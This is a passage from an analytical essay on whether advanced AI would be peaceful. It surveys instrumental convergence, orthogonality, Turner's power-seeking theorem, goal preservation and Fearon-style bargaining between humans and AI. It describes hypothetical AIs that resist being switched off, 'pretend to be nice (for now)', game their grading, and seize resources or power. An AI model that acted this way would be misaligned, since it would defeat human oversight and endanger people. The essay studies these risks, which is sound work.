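The claim that AI has not passed through natural selection may also stop being true. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection doesn't require genes. It needs only the three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI meets all three, since systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and people copy the most successful.

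Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents have more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies will copy the rival or fall behind. A responsible developer can't prevent this just by building a well-behaved AI, because less well-behaved ones may outcompete it.

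The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. The conditions imply that some traits will spread, but don't determine which. If half of all AI systems are ruthless and the rest scrupulous, and developers make three copies of each ruthless system for every two of each scrupulous one, the ruthless share rises to 60 per cent after one generation and 69 per cent after two. If buyers prefer scrupulous systems and the ratio is reversed, the ruthless share falls to 40 per cent and then 31 per cent.

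Boudry and Friederich distinguish blind selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures, from domestication, in which people control reproduction and choose the traits they want. So far AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Market competition needn't change that. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous and partly because of regulation. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, however. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select its AI systems for lethality.

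The comparison with airlines is less reassuring when an AI harms someone other than its buyer. Passengers want safe planes because they would die in a crash. A company that buys an AI to negotiate for it may be happy for the AI to bully its suppliers. Its buying choices would then favour an AI that is obedient to its owner and aggressive towards everyone else.

Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and Hendrycks points out that an AI might succeed by merely appearing useful. If a system behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, testing won't remove the bad behaviour. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness first evolved. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but the coffee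 robot could have a reason to deceive people without any evolved selfishness, and Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave that kind of argument aside.

They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money over many generations. Intelligent systems might instead plan their own successors, so selection would not be blind. But the traits they chose would depend on the goals they already had.

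## The view that intelligence serves any goal and makes power useful

Russell's coffee robot is one case of a more general argument that an AI could be highly intelligent, bear nobody any ill will and still be very dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

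Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, and with more computers it can play more or better chess. In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a powerful enough chess robot would therefore "basically behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting any attempt to switch it off, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

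### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis, which Aaronson disputes, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations.

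By intelligence, Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so someone can accept both orthogonality and moral realism.

Neither thesis is very alarming alone. If only orthogonality were true, an AI might want nothing except to count the grains of sand on a beach, and people could safely leave it alone. If only convergence were true, every superintelligence might seek power but use it kindly. The danger comes from the two together, because an AI's goal may give no weight to people, and even a harmless-sounding goal of that kind gives the AI reasons to take things people need.

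Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, though nobody has a drive to file one. The same reasoning is a reply to LeCun and Zador, who expect AI to be peaceful because it lacks our evolved urges. An AI without those urges could still seek power because power would help it achieve its goals.

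### Possible minds, easily built minds and common minds

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The first is that very intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible. The second is that such agents are no harder to build than other intelligent agents. The third and strongest is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in practice, so knowing how intelligent an AI is does not help predict its goals.

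Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the claim about possibility. He sets aside a few awkward cases, such as an agent that wants to be less intelligent, or one that needs 20 years to check what its goal is. His argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would pursue whatever reward someone plugged into it. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. But we can imagine asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. With its unlimited intelligence, AIXI should come up with a very capable one. Anyone who thinks no such machine is possible has to say that AIXI would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive.

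This makes it seem strange to claim that the machine is impossible. A planner that can work out how to make a billion doses of vaccine could surely work out how to make a billion paperclips, and it is hard to see what would stop an engineer from giving it that goal. Still, this doesn't quite prove that the machine is possible, since even an ideal designer can't find a design that doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison in *Orthogonality Thesis* to support the claim about difficulty. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble planning how to make many. Yudkowsky infers that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well and need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself.

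The claim that intelligence can serve any goal is about which designs are possible, and it leaves open which ones current training methods would produce. Bostrom guessed in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Language models make this guess less certain. Because they learn from human writing, it may be easier to train one to behave like a considerate person than to care only about pi, although a model could behave considerately without having human values.

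Arguments about what is possible provide hardly any evidence that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people often conflate possibility with lack of correlation. In an informal poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. The polls were tiny, but they suggest that even people who know the thesis disagree about what it means.

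The post also gives reasons why intelligence and good aims might be correlated. For instance, most developers want AI that is compatible with people, so most highly capable systems may turn out that way. The correlation would then result from developers' choices, and a developer who chose differently could still build a dangerous system.

A correlation between intelligence and peacefulness in humans counts only against the claim that the two are uncorrelated, and it is direct evidence only about humans. A correlation as weak as −0.2 between intelligence and aggression would still leave many intelligent, aggressive minds, and it would not show that such minds are hard to build. Height and weight are correlated in people, but a sculptor can make a tall, thin statue about as easily as a tall, fat one.

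### Would an agent protect its goals?

Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would usually protect its final goal from change, so an AI with a bad goal would probably keep it. Yudkowsky gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he thinks murder is terrible.

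In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro applies this reasoning to the chess robot, which would resist being made to play draughts as well. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess if it keeps its present goal, and 500 games of each if it accepts the change. It judges both futures by its present goal, which gives draughts no value, so it values the second future half as much as the first. The robot would be content with the new goal afterwards, but that doesn't affect its decision.

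However, agents sometimes have reason to change their final goals. Bostrom says an agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify that it had done so, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise. Omohundro mentions an agent that comes to value revenge, even when taking revenge leaves it worse off, to deter others from harming it. Bargaining could therefore make an AI either more trustworthy or more vindictive. People also change their goals willingly. For example, someone who doesn't care much about children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

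In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to do what the goal requires. A robot that gives up chess no longer has the goal of playing chess, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

Their objection may be right about rationality, but it changes the prediction less than it seems to. The robot still has its old goal when it decides whether to accept the new one. If it always takes the action it expects to lead to the most chess, it will refuse, even if accepting would not be irrational. Whether an AI preserves its goals therefore depends on whether it chooses actions this way, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it does.

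### From useful means to harm

An agent, like the coffee robot, can have a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own existence. Bostrom adds that, for software, preserving the goal may matter more than preserving the program. An AI might accept deletion if it knew that a copy with the same goal would keep running.

Resources are useful for much the same reason. With advanced enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, so an AI that calculated digits of pi could always use more computers and power stations. It might cover farmland with them, and the people who lived off that land would starve. The AI would harm them without hostility, like the farmer destroying the nests. If it also disabled people who might interfere with its work, that would be proactive aggression.

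The AI might be helpful for years beforehand. Bostrom observes that such a machine would cooperate with us for as long as it expected cooperation to produce more digits than destroying us would. If it expected 1,000 trillion digits from working with people and 1,001 trillion from replacing them with computers, it would replace them for the extra 0.1 per cent, because it cares only about the number of digits.

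Bostrom argues that intelligence makes this worse because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which instrumental goals would help it. A simple paperclip machine never considers its off switch. A more intelligent one might resist anyone who tried to turn it off, and one more intelligent still might realise that it would lose and, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "pretend to be nice (for now)". But greater intelligence would also help an AI cure diseases if that were its goal. On this view, intelligence makes agents better at achieving their goals, and whether it makes them more or less harmful depends on those goals.

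Bostrom cautions that extra resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that can't easily acquire and use them. An agent with equally powerful rivals may also find that they have already taken what it wanted. He is most confident in his predictions about a superintelligence that has no serious opposition.

### A theorem about keeping options open

LeCun and Zador suspected that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human psychology onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) responded in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a mathematical proof that doesn't rely on psychology. They showed that in many environments the best plan for most goals is to stay switched on and keep options open.

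In a simple example, an AI must either step left, which switches it off for good, or step right into a room from which it can go to any one of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there. It is patient, so only the end state matters to it. We don't know what it wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states, including the off state, independently from the same distribution. If ties are too rare to matter, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The off state has the highest reward one time in four, so stepping right is the better choice three times in four.

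With nine open end states instead of three, stepping right would be better 90 per cent of the time, and with 99 it would be better 99 per cent of the time.

The theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different rewards, say 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The off state gets the highest reward in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, so stepping right is better in 18 of the 24. An AI with one particular goal may still prefer to be off, but Turner and colleagues show that most rearrangements of its goal would make it prefer to stay on.

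They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could obtain across those goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an AI that has switched off can expect 50. An AI in the room can expect 75, the average for the highest of three such rewards. Stepping right therefore increases the AI's power by this measure.

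The same reasoning applies to the video game *Pac-Man*, where touching a ghost kills the player. A dead player is stuck with one final screen, while a living one can still reach thousands of end states. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the usual score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

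### What the theorem shows about trained systems

The theorem is about optimal agents, which never make a mistake, in a world that has a finite number of states and that they can fully observe. No real AI meets these conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent need only be "retargetable", not optimal. This means roughly that changing some setting, such as its goal, would direct it to different outcomes. Suppose the AI in the small example finds the better step only 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin. It will still step right 67.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5).

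The assumption about goals is harder to relax. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. A system could instead learn habits that earned reward in training, without aiming at reward or at anything else far in the future. Turner later concluded that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study.

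Even if a trained system pursues a goal, nobody picks that goal by shuffling rewards. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swapped the two values, he would prefer to rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, three-quarters of the ways of rearranging his values favour a crime. But it isn't just luck that he is not a criminal, and he doesn't become more likely to commit a crime whenever someone thinks of another one. His upbringing gave him his values, and training does something similar for an AI.

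Turner and colleagues partly concede this point. They say designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad also questions whether counting end states makes sense. Suppose we give the AI in the small example a third step, into a "Dreamland" that it can never leave and where it can do 96 harmless things, such as counting sheep in different ways. There are now 100 end states, and by the same reasoning Dreamland is the best choice 96 per cent of the time. If that is right, we could make most AI systems safe by offering them a Dreamland. If it is wrong, presumably an intelligent agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep. But then the argument about switching off has a problem, because it relied on the number of end states to predict what the agent will choose.

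A defender of the theorem could reply that money and computers make possible outcomes that differ in ways many agents care about, unlike 96 ways of counting sheep. This is plausible, but it requires some knowledge of what the agents care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need any.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, by asking what a rational agent would choose if its desires were selected at random. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more choices open for later. But he thinks these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, and he doesn't find a similar bias towards gathering resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options for the agent,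 because it would have fewer others to interact with.

The strength of the bias depends on how the desires are distributed. In the small example, we assumed that the rewards for A, B and C were independent. If the AI instead cares only about whether it is on or off, A, B and C always have the same reward, and stepping right is better only half the time. If its designers have trained it to value switching off whenever they ask, stepping right may never be better.

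Power over the future also differs from power over people. An agent that wants to save the whales, to use one of Thorstad's examples, has as much reason to keep its options open as one that wants to rule the world. An agent that resists being switched off is a serious problem for its designers, but its resistance doesn't imply that it will disempower humanity.

Despite these criticisms, the theorem still refutes the claim that only a machine with human-like instincts could have a reason to avoid shutdown. But it doesn't establish how likely a real AI is to avoid shutdown, and the figure of three in four is not an estimate of that likelihood.

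Thorstad uses language models as evidence about trained systems. Russell had imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test more drugs. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and it refused, saying that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. The answer shows that the model understood what people want from a cure for cancer. It is weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do, since one that cared only about speed could give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower us would be unlikely to tell us its plans.

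### Bounded goals, mixed goals and rules

The paperclip maximiser has a single goal that it can never fully satisfy. The argument is weaker for an AI that has several goals, or goals it can fully satisfy, but how much weaker depends on the details.

Limiting an AI's goal does not necessarily stop it from seeking more resources. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each check makes success slightly more certain. He adds that this happens only if checking has no relevant downside for the AI. Suppose the AI starts with a 1 per cent doubt, each check halves the remaining doubt, and the downside of each check is as bad for the AI as losing 0.1 percentage points of its chance of success. The first three checks gain 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points, so they are worth doing. The fourth would gain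 only about 0.06, so the AI stops. Time limits can also help. An AI that wants only to deliver coffee by noon has no reason to care whether it survives until one o'clock.

People have mixed goals. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He concludes that, besides showing that power is useful, defenders of the power-seeking argument must show that many AI systems would seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may not want to obliterate its rivals, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

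The more an AI could gain by seizing power, the more it would have to care about us to refrain. Suppose that seizing power would raise the value of its own project from 60 to 100, and would cost humanity 1,000 on the same scale. The AI would gain 40, so it will refrain if it gives our losses more than 4 per cent of the weight it gives its own gains. But if seizing power would raise the value of its project to 10,000, it will refrain only if it gives our losses about ten times as much weight as its own gains. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence could gain the resources of other stars and galaxies. If it values those resources without limit, a slight concern for us may not be enough to stop it from seizing power.

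The reply about the bank also depends on Thorstad's scruples, which intelligence alone did not give him. If he didn't care about fairness or other people, and was sure he would get away with it, his reason for not robbing the bank would disappear. His argument gives us grounds for hope only if AI systems have similar scruples, and the orthogonality thesis implies that we can't assume they do just because they are intelligent.

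Goals about how to act change the argument more. If an AI's rule is never to harm anyone itself, it can obey by refraining, which takes no money, computers or political power. The count of end states no longer applies either. If the AI in the small example cares only about which step it takes, not where the step leads, each of the two steps is better half the time.

The wording of the rule matters a lot, though. An AI that wants to minimise the total amount of harm in the world again has a goal about outcomes, and might injure one person to prevent injuries to two others. And an AI that follows rules while pursuing some other goal still has reasons to seek power in every way its rules permit.

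### Who holds the view now

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strongest form of this view. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training would give a superintelligence strange preferences that nobody intended, and that it would satisfy them by using resources we need to live. They don't expect it to hate us. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that its preferences would be strange. That claim needs separate support, because the possibility of an AI with strange preferences doesn't show that training would produce one.

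Other warnings rely less on general claims about goals. At the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

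Christiano argues from the incentives in training. Developers reward models for getting high scores, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for helping people, and Christiano worries that models are learning to game the grading. An AI that wanted high scores above all would have an obvious reason to take control of whoever or whatever awarded them. This conclusion does not depend on counting possible goals, so the objections to Turner's theorem do little to weaken it. The argument could still fail if developers found a form of grading that models could not game, or if models trained on imperfect grades did not come to care about the grades themselves.

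## The view that peace depends on incentives and the balance of power

On the fourth view, agents of every kind behave roughly like Bostrom's digit-counting machine, which cooperates with people until it expects to get more digits by replacing them. They keep the peace while it benefits them more than fighting would, and intelligence makes them better at judging when it does. It helps them find a peaceful bargain where one exists, or an attack that would benefit them more than any bargain. Whether a more capable AI is more peaceful or more dangerous then depends on its situation, especially on how much people can offer it and how much they can hurt it.

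### When cheating stops paying

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Ann earns more by defecting whatever Ben does. Suppose they play repeatedly for the same payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, and Ben cooperates until Ann defects once, then defects forever. When Ann first defects, she gets $5 instead of $3, but in every later round she gets at most $1 instead of $3. She therefore gains overall from defecting only if the later rounds don't matter much to her.

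Later rounds will usually matter somewhat less to Ann than the present one, because she is impatient or because the game may end first. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the round before, cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½, so the next round must count for at least half as much as this one. At exactly half, Ann's later losses from cheating are worth 2 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2, the same as her immediate gain.

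If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, and Ann values a dollar in the next round at 80 cents now, *d* is 0.72 and she should cooperate. She only needs to foresee what she would lose by cheating, even if she doesn't care about Ben. This suggests that intelligence should promote cooperation when the game repeats, which experimenters can test on both people and AI systems.

But the threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. If Ann found a way to make $50 instead of $5 by cheating, the next round would have to count for about 96 per cent as much as this one. If Ben were so weak that his retaliation still left her with $2.90 a round, the threshold would be about 95 per cent. A cleverer Ann might be better at finding such an opportunity, or at weakening Ben first.

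Cooperation also breaks down if both players know which round is the last. Neither player can punish the other for cheating in that round, so both cheat. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In an endless game, patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if Ben always cheats, Ann does best to cheat too.

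The argument also assumes that a player who has lost out survives to retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. The threat of later punishment deters neither of them, however long they expect to live near each other, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

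### War as a failed bargain

Fearon mainly asks why states ever fight, given that war causes losses on both sides. Both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war would produce, because they would avoid those losses.

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100. A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whether or not it won. A can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, and B can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than fighting. The width of this range, 20, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting.

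The result holds for any balance of power, as long as both sides lose something by fighting, they can divide the prize, and neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. Division is possible more often than it seems. Fearon notes that European princes used to buy and sell territory, and that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts they might otherwise have fought over.

Now suppose A is much stronger. It has a 0.99 chance of winning, and war would do damage worth only 1 to A but still 10 to B. A expects 99 − 1 = 98 from fighting, so it accepts nothing below 98. B expects 1 − 10 = −9, so it would rather give up the whole prize than fight. They still avoid war, but B gets at most 2 of the 100. It may well get nothing, because in Fearon's model a state that can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand asks for the most the other would give up to avoid war.

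So an AI far stronger than us might take nearly everything without ever attacking anyone. This would still be aggression, since aggression includes coercion.

### Why rational agents still fight

If a bargain nearly always exists, something must stop the two sides from reaching it. Sometimes one or both have misjudged their chances of winning. Fearon imagines a dispute over $100 in which war costs each side $20 and each is certain it would win. Each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives $80 to both. Sides may misjudge their chances because leaders believe their own propaganda, or because two general staffs study the same complicated facts and reach different conclusions.

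Fearon regards these as failures of rationality, since perfectly rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. Greater intelligence should make such wars rarer, and it can address this cause of war more directly than any other.

Intelligence helps less when each side knows something the other doesn't. In the first example, suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that war would cost B 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it would cost B only 2. If the cost is 10, B will accept a split that gives A up to 80. If it is 2, B will accept a split that gives A only up to 72. A can demand 72 and be certain to get it. If A demands 80, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 80 and a 20 per cent chance of a war worth 60 to it, for an average of 76. If A is rational, it will therefore demand 80 and accept the 20 per cent risk of war.

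A could ask B how much a war would harm it, but B would have reason to answer "only 2" whether or not that was true, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914, Russian ministers warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. Before their 1904 war with Japan, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence reports, thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have helped them defend themselves.

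More intelligent agents would still have reason to bluff. They might be better at both bluffing and seeing through bluffs. An AI could perhaps prove its intentions in ways that governments can't, for example by letting others inspect its code, though this would also reveal its weaknesses.

The remaining problem arises even when both sides know everything and make no mistakes. Suppose A and B will share a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year would take both. B has a 0.8 chance of winning now, but next year A's chance will rise from 0.2 to 0.9. War costs each side 10. If they fight now, B can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 and A can expect 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would prefer an agreement that gave B 80 and A 20 each year, for totals of 160 and 40.

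But A can't bind itself to keep this agreement. Next year B can expect only 10 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so A could demand the whole prize and B would have to give way. Even if A handed over all of this year's 100, B would get only 100 in total, less than the 150 it expects from war. So B attacks now because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even though it doesn't expect A to attack it later.

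Intelligence doesn't remove this problem, and a more intelligent B would see its decline coming sooner. The two sides need a way to make promises binding, such as a court that can enforce them or, as Fearon suggests, a way for the rising side to give up some of its new strength. Very capable agents might invent better methods. Bostrom, for example, describes an agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets others check that it has done so. But an AI that is rapidly becoming more capable is a rising power, so people have a reason to act against it early, and the AI has a reason to expect that they will.

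An advantage in striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning by attacking first but only 0.4 by attacking second, it needs at least 60 to refrain from attacking. B has a 0.6 chance of winning by attacking first, so it needs at least 50. Together they need 110, so no division would keep both from attacking. Fearon doubts that this alone has started many wars, since the great powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of bargains that would last. An AI that could disable its opponents' computers in minutes might gain more from striking first than any army did in 1914.

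### Contracts between people and machines

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans and have different goals from their owners. Such a system is property under current law. If its goals overlap by 40 per cent with those of the company that owns it, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Like Russell's coffee robot, the AI then has a reason to stop the company and anyone who would help it.

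Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects the worst that humans can do to it.

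They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to wipe each other out would be worthless, since after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce contracts for millions of small exchanges, such as a vaccine for computing time. Without a contract, each exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma with the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a contract, a party that cheats has to pay damages and ends up with 2 instead of 5, so both do better by honouring the deal and getting 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned just over 5,000, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

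In this calculation, the last exchange is worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but this is true only up to a point. If each exchange counts for 99.9 per cent as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better however long the trade might last. To match 5,000, each exchange must count for at least 99.94 per cent as much as the last, which is quite possible if thousands of exchanges take place every day. Peace then depends on how much the two sides trade and how patient they are, not just on whether they trade.

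Even when trading is worth more than attacking, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Suppose a long future of trade is worth 6,000 to an AI. If it trades peacefully, it gets 6,000 if people are peaceful and nothing if they attack. If it attacks, it gets 5,000 if people are peaceful and 1,000 if they attack too. It should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. This is partly why Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to trade. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them.

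Their reasons for rejecting some other rights follow Fearon closely. A right of AIs to improve themselves could shift power quickly and make everyone's promises less credible. A right to privacy would make it harder for people to judge AIs' strength. A right not to be deleted, by itself, would take from people whatever it gave to AIs, so AIs would doubt that people would keep respecting it.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The evidence on wars between states is more mixed. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In these cases, both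 sides were human and neither could easily do without the other's work, so they are weak evidence about trade with an AI that could easily do without human work.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

AIs might still have reason to trade with people even if they became better than us at every kind of work. Economists' standard argument for this is comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein illustrate with two workers. Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, she hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

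In the same way, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might trade with people to have its computers maintained. It could do the repairs better itself by controlling robots, but that would take computing time away from the search for primes. In return for the work, it could offer something easy for it to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. The argument still holds as the AI becomes more intelligent, because the more valuable its computing time is, the more it gains by leaving other jobs to people.

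The incentive for peace fails if the AI is short of something people need. An AI that is short of advanced computer chips can gain by employing people, since they can live without the chips. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people need to survive, would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

The argument also has a gap, because comparative advantage shows that an AI could do better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that it would do better by trading than by conquering them. Suppose an AI gains 10 units a year by trading with us and could gain 50 by taking the land and power stations we use. It would then keep trading only if conquest also brought losses of more than 40 units a year.

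Salib and Goldstein recognise that incentives can keep the peace only if the gains from trade and the losses from war matter to an AI, and that neither would matter to an AI of unlimited power. They argue that an AI could become very powerful before this happened, because it would first have to be able to defeat humanity with trivial losses, and so quickly that people had no time to destroy the things it wanted. People could try to keep war damaging for an AI, for example by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt us.

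An AI might also use the wealth it earned from trade to become powerful enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein would grant it rights on the condition that it not buy weapons or improve its own abilities without human oversight. This resembles Fearon's case of a rising state that limits its own strength to avoid a war. The restrictions could work while people can still detect and punish a breach, but those are the conditions that an AI growing in power is most likely to undermine.

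### Cooperation that leaves people out

Sumner's optimism depends on cooperators dominating the future and on their cooperating with humans. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, treats these as separate claims. Evolution gives the first some support, since animals and plants evolved from single cells that cooperated.

Under the bargaining model, the first claim could be true and the second false. Several AI systems of similar strength would have good reasons to keep their agreements with each other, because any of them could retaliate if another broke one. Those reasons would not protect anyone too weak to retaliate. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria settled their rivalries without a war among themselves by each taking a piece of Poland, which was too weak to resist.

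McCluskey thinks our place in such a future depends partly on whether AIs have altruistic goals. He sees a weak tendency for people to have treated cats and chickens better as people have become richer, but not as they have become more intelligent. A very rich AI might likewise find it cheap to treat us well, but it would still have to care about us a little.

Even an AI that cared about us might not leave us free. McCluskey compares this to how parents have increasingly stopped children from wandering alone, treating them like zoo animals whose keepers put safety ahead of happiness. People in that position would be at peace and perhaps well fed, but would have no way to bargain for more.

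## Are more intelligent people less violent?

More intelligent people are fairly clearly less violent, by a modest amount. It is harder to tell whether their intelligence is the reason, because people who do well on intelligence tests have also had calmer homes and more schooling on average, and may have inherited a calmer temperament.

### The Swedish conscripts

The best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades the state tested the intelligence of nearly every young man and kept a register of convictions. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the two sets of records for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The men took the test when they reported for military service, usually at 18, and the researchers counted their violent convictions from 1973 to 2009. These included assault, robbery,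 homicide, threats and unlawful coercion, but not sexual offences.

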